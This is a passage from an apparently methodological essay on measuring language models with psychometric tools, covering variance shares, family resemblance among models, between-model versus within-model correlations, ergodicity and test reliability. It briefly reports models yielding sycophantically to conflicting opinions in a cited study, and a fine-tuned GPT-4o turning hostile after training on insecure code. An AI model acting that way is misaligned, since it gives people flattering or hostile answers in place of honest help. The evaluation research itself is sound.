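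Anand found much smaller differences between models on benchmarks of open-ended requests. He tested 14 models with three prompt setups each (42 configurations) and had nine AI judges score the answers from 0 to 5. Differences between configurations accounted for 4.1–4.5% of the variance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% on Arena-Hard. Among ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9–4.2% on three of his four question sets and 15.7% on Arena-Hard.

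The 4.5% share describes single scores, but testers average many of them. On MT-Bench, the variance between configurations was .044 and the variance from their interaction with questions was .286. Averaging over 30 questions cut the interaction variance to below .010. Adding questions doesn't reduce the disagreement between judges about particular configurations, so reliability with a single judge from Anand's panel could not exceed .60, however many questions the tester added. With only the six current judges on the panel, the limit was about .80.

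Different prompt setups for the same model accounted for 55.7% of the variance between configurations on MT-Bench, so only about 2% of the total variance, rather than 4.5%, came from differences between models. This makes fine distinctions nearly worthless. A test with one judge puts neighbors in the true top ten configurations in the wrong order 45–49% of the time.

Equivalent prompts can produce different answers from the same model. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models, each of which played five personas. They used five equivalent versions of the persona's description, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols (1 to 5 or A to E, for instance). On a Big Five questionnaire, switching between equivalent prompts moved the answers by about half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. Changes to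 the instructions and the symbols usually had the largest effect. For many questions, the choice among equivalent prompts explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did.

This is partly because, as Schwager and colleagues point out, a person exists before taking a questionnaire, whereas a model's prompt creates the respondent as well as supplying the questions. Their shares describe variation within each model, so they don't show how far models differ from one another. The persona mattered more in larger models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters (weights).

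Larger models' answers also change when the questions are reordered. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues shuffled the questions of two personality inventories into 250 different orders. They set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all sampling randomness. In models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question still had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

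The most relevant experiment for the purchasing company is in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* by Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026). Each of five commercial models played 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The researchers multiplied every payoff by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. In game theory this leaves the game unchanged, much as a price is the same in dollars or cents. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate nevertheless ranged from .274 to .910, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between .371 and .452. The other four models all stayed between .371 and .872, so Grok was the least cooperative of the five at one scale and the most cooperative at another.

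The game was also played in five languages. Most of the variance in average cooperation came from the model and from its interaction with the language. The interaction between model and payoff scale accounted for three times as much variance as the scale alone. These interactions change how the models rank from one language or payoff scale to another. Part of the language effect may come from a flaw in the Arabic and Chinese prompts, which described penalties but told the agent to maximize its reward. The payoff scale had its largest effects when payoffs were smallest, so a company whose game uses 3 and 5 points would probably avoid the worst of them.

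Scores on cooperation games differ more between games than between model families. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open models from 12 families on six such games. They scored play from 0, the best result for the group, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. The standard deviation was .084 between model families and, going by the study's coefficients, about .19 between games, or about five times as much variance. Using a second version of the prompt made no difference.

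### Why the shares disagree

In these studies the models' share of the variance ranges from about 2% to 51%. The task explains part of the difference, as the two measures from the plastic-bottle experiment show. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found similar contrasts. When three AI judges classified responses as safe or unsafe, 43.9% of the variance came from disagreement about particular responses, and less than 5% came from the wording of the judges' prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the questions accounted for 43.4% and the prompts for 0.5%. Wording probably matters less when a question has one right answer.

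The share also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on scoring language learners' answers with AI, counts only rewordings that convey the same instructions and scale. Haase and colleagues used some rewordings of that kind, but also prompts that assigned a creative persona or warned against generic ideas. If they had used only such rewordings, the prompts' share would presumably have been smaller. If it had fallen to zero and everything else, including the models, had stayed the same, the models' share for originality would have risen from 41% to 64%.

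The right choice of prompts depends on the claim being made. Rewordings of a prompt show whether a score depends on incidental phrasing. A company that wants to know how a model will behave for thousands of customers needs prompts as varied as those customers will write.

The share of variance that comes from differences between models depends on which models a study includes, just as restricted range lowers a correlation among basketball professionals. When Anand's judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving points, configurations accounted for 33.7% of the variance if their answer came first. Without the models from 2023, the share was 19.8%. A buyer usually chooses among a few strong current models, so a share from a study that also included old or weak ones will be too high for that choice.

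### Models as a sample

Reliability and validity both describe a population, and the usual formulas treat the test-takers as a random sample from it. An employer can say who the applicants are, but nobody can draw up a similar list for models. It could include every model ever released, only those on sale today, or also those that companies trained but never released, and it will be different next year. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends treating the models as fixed when a study uses a specific set. The results then apply only to those models, so they don't help a company that wants a forecast for the next release.

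A small sample of models also makes the estimated variance between them very uncertain. Haase and colleagues give the models' share of the variance in originality as 40.9%, with an interval of 40.3% to 41.6%. They calculated that interval by resampling answers within each model and prompt, so it covers repeats of the experiment with the same 12 models and ten prompts, but not a different choice of models. By the standard formula for a variance estimated from 12 independent units, the true variance between models could be anywhere from half to nearly three times the estimate.

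Models aren't independent of one another, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text and often release several versions with shared data and methods. Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, a practice called distillation. Even the ten models that Kriegmair and Wulff chose for their diversity included two from Alibaba and two from OpenAI.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike models are by comparing their mistakes, because two good models will agree on the right answers anyway. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points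 to the rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A researcher who grouped models by developer would have counted them as independent.

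Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, people will also tend to choose it, and comparing models' agreement with random guessing overstates how similar the models are. But that wouldn't explain why models from the same developer agree more than models from different developers. Anand found a similar pattern among open models used as judges, which disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them.

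Models from the same family can also score very differently. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models, and it partly reflected how readily a model claims to have experiences. Scores on this dimension ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, so two closely named products from one company differed by more than half the range.

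### What family resemblance costs

To see how much family resemblance matters, suppose the company tests 25 models and finds a correlation of .30 between their cooperation in the game and the share of agreements they keep. The standard confidence interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), whose sampling error is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(N−3).

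z = .310
standard error = 1/√22 = .213
interval for z = .310 ± 1.96 × .213 = −.108 to .727

Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −.11 to .62. Even with 25 unrelated models, the data are consistent with anything from a slightly misleading test to one better than any single predictor of human job performance.

Now suppose the 25 models come from five families of five. Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect, 1 + ρ(n−1), where n is the size of a group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike its members are. Dividing the number of units by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent units that would be equally informative.

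That version of the formula is for an average. A correlation depends on products, so it needs a small change. Let x be a model's score and y its outcome, both in standard units. The correlation is roughly the average of xy over the models. If the true correlation is zero, the products xy for two models in one family correlate at ρxρy, where ρx is the family resemblance in scores and ρy the resemblance in outcomes. The design effect is therefore

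1 + (n−1)ρxρy

If ρx and ρy are each about .71, their product is .5 and the design effect is 1 + 4 × .5 = 3. The 25 models then provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The formula is only approximate when the true correlation isn't zero, but it shows roughly how much information is lost. The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of resemblance.

| ρx × ρy | Effective number of models | 95% interval for r = .30 |
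|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −.11 to .62 |
| .09 | 18 | −.19 to .67 |
| .5 | 8 | −.49 to .82 |
| 1 | 5 | −.79 to .93 |

Resemblance within a family does harm only when it affects both columns. If models in a family play the game alike but differ freely in how they keep agreements, the product of ρx and ρy is zero. Plisiecki and colleagues' results suggest that the resemblance can be weak for some traits, and .5 is an invented figure, so the true value for a given test may lie anywhere in the table. The company could estimate ρx and ρy from its own data, though five families are too few for a good estimate.

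A researcher needs about 44 independent models to distinguish a correlation of .30 from zero. If the product of the two measures' within-family correlations is .5, the researcher needs about 130 models, in 26 families of five. At the same product, the 41 models in 12 families that Kumar and colleagues tested would be equivalent to fewer than 20 independent models.

Researchers can include model families in their statistical model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does so in its regressions because the confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow. But these corrections work badly with few groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups and warns that, with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time.

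Linguists face the same difficulty because languages descend from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) reports a clear correlation across language families between the kind of affixes a language has and whether it has prepositions or postpositions. Within families, the estimated correlation is .50, but its interval runs from −.67 to .98, so the data can't show whether the two features are related there. A company choosing between two models from the same developer needs the equivalent of this within-family estimate.

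### Models made to order

One objection is that testers can easily make up for a shortage of models by writing a thousand system prompts or fine-tuning a model in many directions, whereas they can't produce a thousand job applicants with chosen temperaments. This is also cheap. The 2,000 games that each model played in Han and colleagues' study cost between about $4 and $67 per model.

Manufactured units add information in some cases. Anand's 42 configurations came from only 14 models, but on MT-Bench the prompt setup changed the results so much that two configurations of one model correlated at only about .44. If their outcomes also correlated at .44, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × .44², or 1.39, and the 42 configurations would provide as much information as about 30 independent units. On a set of questions Anand had selected to separate systems, the prompt setup made no difference.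 He ran those questions on 12 models with three setups each, so if the outcomes didn't differ between setups either, the 36 configurations would provide only as much information as 12 independent units.

Researchers who construct a sample of models also decide how much it varies, so they can get almost any correlation. The formula that corrects a correlation for restricted range also shows how much widening the range raises it. If a test correlates .30 with conduct among ordinary models, and researchers add extremely selfish and extremely generous configurations until the standard deviation of the scores triples, the correlation rises to .69, assuming the relation stays linear. The test still predicts an ordinary model's conduct no better than before.

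Differences that researchers create through prompts or fine-tuning may also be unlike those that already exist between models. An instruction to be selfish can lower both a model's game score and the share of agreements it keeps. This shows that the instruction works in both settings, but not that two models without it will differ in the same way in both. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. For example, training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile in unrelated conversations.

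The same instruction can also affect models differently. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". At all but the two smallest payoff scales, the cooperative instruction raised cooperation by 21 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 68 points in Qwen3 235B. Han and colleagues suspect that the prompt's police interrogation story left it unclear whether to cooperate with the partner or the police. Suppose the instruction made both models keep more of their agreements with suppliers. Then across configurations that differ in this instruction, the game score would correlate positively with kept agreements for Claude and negatively for Qwen. Testing a thousand configurations of Claude would estimate its correlation precisely but wouldn't reveal that Qwen's is negative.

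Manufacturing works well for a narrower purpose. If the company has already chosen a model and wants the best system prompt for it, the units are prompts, and the population is the set of prompts it might plausibly write. The company can draft 200 of them, have the agent play the game under each, try the same prompts in a sample of negotiations, and correlate the two sets of scores.

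## Correlations across models and correlations within one model

The purchasing company could try 200 system prompts to learn which ones make its chosen model keep more agreements, but it would not learn whether a different model would keep more. A cooperation game could help the company choose a prompt but be useless or misleading for choosing a model, or the reverse.

To choose a model, the company needs the between-model correlation, which is computed across different models. It is high when the models that cooperate more in the game also keep more agreements. To choose a prompt, the company needs the within-model correlation, which is computed across prompts, contexts or settings of one model. It is high when the contexts that make the model more cooperative in the game also make it keep more agreements. A researcher who computes one coefficient across many models and prompts gets a mixture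 of the two.

### How the two correlations combine

Suppose the company tests several models under the same number of prompts each. For every combination of model and prompt, it records a game score x and a share of kept agreements y. We can split each score's distance from the overall average into two parts:

x − overall average = (model's average − overall average) + (x − model's average)

The same split works for y. The covariance is the average product of the two distances, and multiplying out their parts gives four products. Two of them pair a model's average on one measure with its deviations from its average on the other, and these cancel because a model's deviations from its own average add up to zero. That leaves

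total covariance = covariance of the models' averages + average covariance within models

Dividing by the standard deviations of x and y turns this into correlations:

r total = ηx ηy r between + √(1−ηx²) √(1−ηy²) r within

- ηx² is the share of the variance in game scores that comes from differences between the models' averages, and ηy² is the same share for kept agreements.
- r between is the correlation between the models' average game scores and their average shares of kept agreements.
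- r within is the correlation between the deviations from those averages, pooled over all the models.
- r total is the correlation a researcher gets by treating every combination of model and prompt as a separate unit.

Suppose that models account for a fifth of the variance in both measures, that r between is .6 and that r within is −.2. Then

r total = .2 × .6 + .8 × (−.2) = .12 − .16 = −.04

Numbers like these could arise if careful models both cooperate in the game and keep their promises, and if telling any model to be agreeable makes it cooperate more but also promise suppliers more than the company can deliver.

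The test is quite good for choosing a model but slightly misleading for choosing a prompt. By the arcsine formula, a model with an above-average game score has a 70% chance of keeping an above-average share of agreements. A prompt that raises a model's game score above its usual level has only a 44% chance of raising the model's share of kept agreements above its usual level. A researcher who saw only the correlation of −.04 would probably discard the test.

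The total correlation also depends on which models and prompts the researcher included. In the table, r between stays at .6 and r within stays at −.2, and only the models' share of the variance changes.

| Models' share of the variance in both measures | r total |
|---|---|
| 5% | −.16 |
| 20% | −.04 |
| 25% | .00 |
| 50% | .20 |
| 80% | .44 |

A study of very different models under similar prompts would therefore find the test useful, while a study of similar models under very different prompts would find it harmful, even though the two studies differ only in their samples. This could easily happen, since differences between models account for about 2% to 51% of the variance in scores in published studies.

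The total correlation can be low even when a test ranks the models perfectly, if models account for much more of the variance in one measure than in the other. Suppose models account for 80% of the variance in game scores but only 5% of the variance in kept agreements. Then ηx ηy is √(.8 × .05), or .20. If r within is zero, a test that ranked the models perfectly would have a total correlation of only .20.

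Averaging each model's results before correlating them removes this problem only if the averages cover enough prompts. If the company gave each model its own random draw of four prompts, a quarter of the within-model covariance and variance in the example above would remain in the averages, and the correlation across models would be about .20 instead of .60. With 40 prompts per model, it would be about .53. Giving every model the same prompts also helps, because effects that all models share don't change the models' ranking.

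### Ergodicity

Psychologists know this problem from research on people. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) repeats an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people, those who type faster make fewer errors, because experienced typists are both quicker and more accurate. But any one person who speeds up makes more errors. A manager could therefore use typing speed to hire accurate typists, but telling them to hurry would make them less accurate.

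Findings about differences between people also describe changes within a person when the process is ergodic. The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought this concept over from physics. In *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025), Hamaker and Schuurman divide ergodicity into two conditions. Stationarity means a person's average, variance and correlations stay the same over time. Homogeneity means these are the same for everyone. If both hold, measuring a thousand people once gives the same distribution as measuring one person a thousand times.

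People rarely meet either condition. They learn and age, which breaks stationarity, and they differ in their usual levels, which breaks homogeneity. Even when an effect is the same for everyone, the correlation across people may not match the correlation within each person. In an example by Hamaker and Schuurman, a drink reduces every person's anxiety by the same amount. Yet on any given evening, the people who have drunk more are more anxious than the rest, because people who usually drink a lot also tend to be anxious.

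Fisher and colleagues checked how far real data depart from ergodicity. They used six earlier studies that had repeatedly measured people's moods, symptoms or heart rates. In each study, they compared snapshots of the whole group, one for each round of measurement, with individuals' records over time. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes one of their more striking results, that fear and avoidance correlated positively in every comparison across people, but the correlations varied much more within individuals. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

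Revelle and Wilt also report, in *The Dynamics of Personality*, that the correlation between a person's good and bad moods ranges from strongly negative in some people to strongly positive in others. Each person's correlation is stable over several weeks, so these differences aren't just noise.

Molenaar and Campbell's *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* concludes that when a process isn't ergodic, psychologists have to study variation within individuals directly. They can still look for general laws. Molenaar's *On the necessity to use person-specific data analysis approaches in psychology* presents a method for analyzing each person separately and then searching for a model that fits them all.

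Tests are still useful in hiring because employers select on lasting differences between people. An ergodic population would have no such differences, since homogeneity requires everyone to have the same long-run average. But non-ergodicity does limit what an employer can infer from a validity coefficient. Conscientiousness correlates with job performance at .21 across people, which doesn't imply that a given worker performs better in the weeks when he is more conscientious.

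Language models are closer to stationary than people are, because their weights stay fixed between updates. But they are far from homogeneous. Claude and Qwen, for example, reacted in opposite ways to the same cooperative instruction. A correlation across models therefore can't substitute for a correlation within one model.

### A study across 25 models

Two studies from June 2026 tested whether models' answers to questionnaires predict their behavior, one across models and the other within individual models. Neither tested a game as a predictor, so they are relevant to the purchasing company's problem mainly for their designs.

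Contreras compared his 25 models' self-descriptions with their answers to 20 everyday requests, four for each of his five factors. Each request invited the relevant behavior without requiring it. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, gave a model the chance to be bold. Every model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 answers. Contreras had 151 people rate a sample of 300 answers and scored the models from these ratings, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

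The correlations across models averaged .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18.

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 |
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 |

To estimate the reliability of the ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and compared the two sets of averages. With these reliability estimates, the attenuation formula puts the highest correlations that could be observed between .55 and .78, so unreliable ratings can't explain most of the low results. The clearest example is guardedness, a model's tendency toward caution and refusal. Raters agreed more about guardedness than about any other trait, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match the ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described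 itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

Verbosity looks more promising. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between self-descriptions and ratings from .40 to .71, though the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −.18 to .70. When Contreras calculated the correlation separately for each request, it averaged .22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 requests. These are also correlations across models, since each one compares 25 models on the same request. But models that called themselves verbose hardly wrote more words (r = .12). Contreras suggests that the self-descriptions track unrequested additions such as disclaimers and offers of further help.

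The choice of raters also mattered. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings from a panel of AI judges, but only at .18 with human ratings. The difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested. Still, a company that checked a questionnaire only against AI judges could greatly overestimate its validity.

The sample limits what the study can show about any single factor. The 25 models come from 17 developers, so some are related, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The result for the average is firmer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also found little relation across models. Their rankings on human tests of sexism, racism and moral views had negative or weakly positive correlations with their rankings on related tasks.

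### A study within 11 models

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier studies had used questionnaires that were too general. Even in people, Big Five traits predict particular actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. The theory of planned behavior focuses on people's intentions to do a particular thing, which correlate more strongly with whether they do it, at about .47. A questionnaire based on this theory therefore includes items about the specific behavior, such as whether the respondent intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

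The researchers gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models and had them do four tasks. In a gambling game, the models chose how many cards to flip. In a test of sycophancy, they answered moral dilemmas, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again. In the honesty task, they rated their confidence in factual answers twice. The last task was a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures stereotyped associations.

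Each specific questionnaire asked about one of two policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain, and the outcome was how well the model's behavior fitted that policy. The researchers repeated each questionnaire under 27 settings, combining three temperatures, three random seeds and three very plain system prompts. This gave about 54 pairs of values per model and task. They computed the correlation separately for each model and then averaged the correlations across models.

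| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, their correlation averaged .40 across the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks, close to the human figure. The Big Five questionnaire's correlation with any of these tasks was at most .07. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, most of the correlation remained for honesty and none for sycophancy.

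The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one version of the experiment matched its behavior in the other under the same settings. This is the study's closest estimate of the criterion's reliability, but it isn't a pure one, because moving the task to its own conversation also removed any mention of the policy. For sycophancy, that changed the behavior. Models almost never gave in to the conflicting opinion after a questionnaire about independent judgment, but they gave in 43% of the time after one about deferring and 55% of the time with no questionnaire.

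Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention any policy, cut the rate to 17%. It also raised the average number of cards flipped from 8.9 to 13.2. A company that has its agent play the cooperation game and then negotiate in the same conversation might likewise change the behavior it wants to predict.

The 54 pairs per model behind the .40 correlation are also less varied than their number suggests. In scatter plots of the honesty, sycophancy and implicit-bias results, the points form two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation there comes mostly from the difference between the two policies. The card game was the only case in which self-reports and behavior also rose and fell together under a single policy. The published interval for the average, .37 to .43, treats the settings as separate observations, so it is probably much too narrow for a claim about new policies.

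The two-policy design may also explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. The models' stereotyped associations hardly changed between policies. If a model endorses unbiased sorting more strongly than quick, intuitive sorting and then behaves the same way after both questionnaires, its behavior will fit the policy it endorsed less. That would produce a negative correlation even if nothing in the models resembled the process Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to, in which people strengthen a bias by trying to suppress it.

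The correlation differed greatly between models, which the average does not show. Across all four tasks, the correlation in a shared conversation was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from the same developer. In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, at .65 and .66. Fisher and colleagues found the same failure of homogeneity in people.

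Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the Big Five failed because its traits are too broad, not because of measurement noise, since the items of each scale agreed well with one another. But agreement among items doesn't show that a difference between two settings will reappear when the questionnaire is repeated. When they repeated it under the same settings, the two sets of trait scores correlated at only .01 to .10. With a reliability of .10 for the trait and .41 for the card game, the observed correlation can be at most .20 under the attenuation formula. Changing the seed or the temperature apparently doesn't change a model's general traits in any lasting way, so there was little for the test to predict.

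A further experiment gives better evidence against the Big Five. The researchers replaced the settings with 30 characters described in the system prompt, such as a retired businessman or a youth pastor. The repeatability of openness scores rose from .01 to .61, but openness still didn't reliably predict behavior. The characters also didn't restore the correlation between specific intentions and behavior in any of the nine models that had lost it in separate conversations. Giving an agent a cautious character may therefore lead it to describe itself as cautious without making its choices more cautious.

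### Why the results are compatible

| | Contreras | Kocielnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One of 25 models | One setting of a model, about 54 for each of 11 models |
| Predictor | General self-descriptions | Specific intentions, or Big Five traits |
| Criterion | Human ratings of open-ended answers | Choices in four tasks |
| Main result | .09 | .40 for specific intentions in a shared conversation on three tasks |

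The formula for r total allows any combination of between-model and within-model correlations, so .09 between models and .40 within a model could both be right even for the same questionnaire and task. But the questionnaires and tasks also differed here, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of units alone. Contreras asked about general habits in separate conversations, while Kocielnik and colleagues got their highest figures by asking about the task at hand just before the model did it.

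Kocielnik and colleagues also estimated both relations for the same scales, and their data allow a better comparison. More neurotic people tend to take fewer risks. Within models, neuroticism had almost no relation to the number of cards flipped, which measured risk-taking (a standardized slope of −.05, where positive values fit the human pattern). Across models, the slope was .63, with an interval from .21 to 1.05. So models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, but a given model didn't become more careful under the settings in which its neuroticism score was higher.

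That is one of eight combinations of trait and task, and it is based on only 11 models. Only one other combination showed a clear relation across models, and it went against the human pattern. Kocielnik and colleagues still suggest that self-reports could help in choosing a model. Contreras's results count against this, because he tested more than twice as many models and used a questionnaire designed for them.

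For the specific questionnaires, the slopes across models were mostly close to zero, but the scoring makes them hard to interpret. The outcome measured how well a model fit the named policy, and in three of the tasks the two policies were opposites. A model that always takes big risks fits the bold policy well and the careful one badly, and a model that never takes big risks does the reverse, so both average out in the middle. This scoring removes much of the difference between models that a buyer would want to know about.

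### What a buyer and a developer need

A buyer choosing a model needs the between-model correlation. Contreras's design is suited to measuring this, although his questionnaire turned out to be a poor predictor. The correlation should also come from models like those on the shortlist, averaged over prompts like those the buyer will use. A high correlation within each model wouldn't help, because it doesn't show which model has the higher average.

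A developer who has chosen a model and is writing its system prompt needs that model's within-model correlation. The correlations for the two Claude models had opposite signs, so using another model's figure, or an average over several models, would be risky. The correlation should be computed across prompts the developer might use, since small changes in temperature or seed may barely change the behavior. The test and the task should be in separate conversations, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend, unless the test will also come first in deployment.

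A company choosing a model and a prompt together might seem to need r total, since it is picking from a list of combinations. It can do better by keeping the two parts of each score separate. In the invented example, ranking the combinations by their raw game scores is worthless, because r total is −.04. But the company could give credit for a model's high average and take some away when a prompt pushes the score above that average. The share of the variance in kept agreements that such a forecast explains is

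ηy² r between² + (1 − ηy²) r within² = .2 × .36 + .8 × .04 = .104

The forecast would therefore correlate at √.104, or .32, with the share of agreements kept. This is about the same as the revised figure for cognitive ability tests in people, although it comes from the same scores that had seemed to predict nothing.

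## Resetting a model and testing an exact copy

A correlation compares units with one another, such as models or prompts, but the purchasing company can also learn a lot from a single agent. Unlike an employer testing a person, the company can return the agent to the same starting point and test it again as often as it likes. It can also run an exact copy on samples of the work the agent will do.

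### Washing Mr. Brown's brain

Psychologists imagined this kind of retesting long before anyone could do it. In 1968, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick published the standard account of classical test theory, in which every observed score is a true score plus random error. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) traces the idea to astronomy. Astronomers who measure a planet's position many times get slightly different results, and they can treat the average as the true position because one measurement doesn't affect the next. But a person who hears the same question a hundred times gets tired, learns, and remembers earlier answers.

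Lord and Novick got around this with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. A researcher asks a Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, then washes his brain and asks again. Mr. Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. His true score is the probability that he says yes, which the researcher estimates from the proportion of yeses over many repetitions. In another version, a huge number of replicas of Mr. Brown each answer once.

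Borsboom and colleagues point out that this thought experiment gives the term "true score" a meaning, whereas Einstein's and Galileo's argued for or against theories. Reliability depends on the thought experiment too, since in theory it is the correlation between two sets of scores with a brainwashing in between. In practice, psychologists have to use an ordinary retest, and the theory doesn't specify how long to wait. People still remember their answers after an hour and may have changed after a year.

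Taking one test can also affect someone's score on a different one. In *on measuring people twice* (2009), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a student who rates how vivid her mental images are and then immediately takes a test of visual memory. Her rating may change how she approaches the memory test, so the two scores could correlate even if vivid imagery doesn't help memory.

To keep a language model from remembering earlier questions, a tester only has to start a new conversation. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models a battery of 157 items in two languages, five times. It sent each item as a separate request that included no earlier questions or answers, for a total of 14,130 requests with each of two prompts.

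Sometimes a tester doesn't need to repeat the question. For seven of his 25 models, Contreras could see the probability the network gave to each possible answer. Average scores calculated from these probabilities agreed almost perfectly with the averages of 30 actual runs (r = .999). If Mr. Brown were a language model giving a one-word answer, a single pass through the network would be enough to calculate his true score. A game of 200 rounds can unfold in too many ways to calculate the score like this, so the company still has to sample.

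### Local homogeneity

Psychologists can't erase people's memory of a question and ask it again, so they can't check whether a pattern they find by comparing people also holds within each person. Suppose 70% of people at a certain level of intelligence answer an arithmetic question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or seven in ten might always get it right and the others never. If everyone answers only once, the data look the same in both cases.

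Local homogeneity is the assumption that a measurement model has the same form within a person as between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden called it untestable in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), because it concerns the answers people would give if their brains could be washed between questions. They also warned that a good fit to group data doesn't support it. They described simulations by Molenaar and his colleagues in which the number of underlying factors varied from person to person, yet a model with only one or two factors fitted the group's data very well.

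The assumption is most plausible for changeable states such as mood, where one person may vary over time in the same way that people differ from each other. It is least plausible for very stable traits, because a trait that never changes can explain differences between people but not why one person's answers vary from day to day.

Resetting the models lets the company test part of the assumption. Suppose ten models cooperate on their opening move an average of 70% of the time. The company can have each model make the opening move 100 times, each time in a fresh context. If every model cooperates about 70 times, they share the same propensity to cooperate. If seven models always cooperate and three never do, 70% is the group's average, and no model cooperates at that rate.

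If a tester resets the model before every item, only chance varies between runs, and it varies independently for each item. Answers to two items therefore can't be correlated within one model, even if they are strongly correlated across models. A trait that shows up as a pattern of correlations among items can appear within a model only if something else varies, such as the prompt. When Kocielnik and colleagues varied the settings, they found a relation between neuroticism and caution across models, but it was almost absent within individual models. That result covers only one trait and one task, but it gives no reason to assume local homogeneity in models.

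### What thirty runs buy

Repetition removes chance error, and a formula from the early days of test theory shows how quickly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives this formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

ρk = kρ / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one run and ρk is the reliability of the average of k runs. The formula follows from the definition of reliability. Suppose scores from a single run have a variance of 1, of which .30 comes from real differences between models and .70 from chance. Averaging 30 runs leaves the .30 unchanged and divides the .70 by 30, which gives .023. The new reliability is .30 / .323, or .93.

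| Runs per model | Reliability | Highest correlation to expect with a perfectly measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .55 |
| 5 | .68 | .83 |
| 10 | .81 | .90 |
| 20 | .90 | .95 |
| 30 | .93 | .96 |
| 100 | .98 | .99 |

(The last column is the square root of the reliability, from the attenuation formula.)

Psychologists use the same formula for people, but they have to add new questions instead of repeating old ones, and people won't sit through a test 30 times as long. A test with a reliability of .30 would be nearly useless in hiring, but for a model, repeating the questions may fix the problem for a few dollars.

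*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had AI judges answer each question 50 times and found that the benefit of repetition flattened out after about 20. In a study by Plisiecki and colleagues, three questionnaire items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the paired answers correlated at only .55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires. The researchers averaged each model's answers to these items within each questionnaire, and the two averages correlated at .915 across 50 models. The Spearman–Brown formula would predict about .98 from the figure of .55, but it assumes that all the items measure the same thing, and these didn't.

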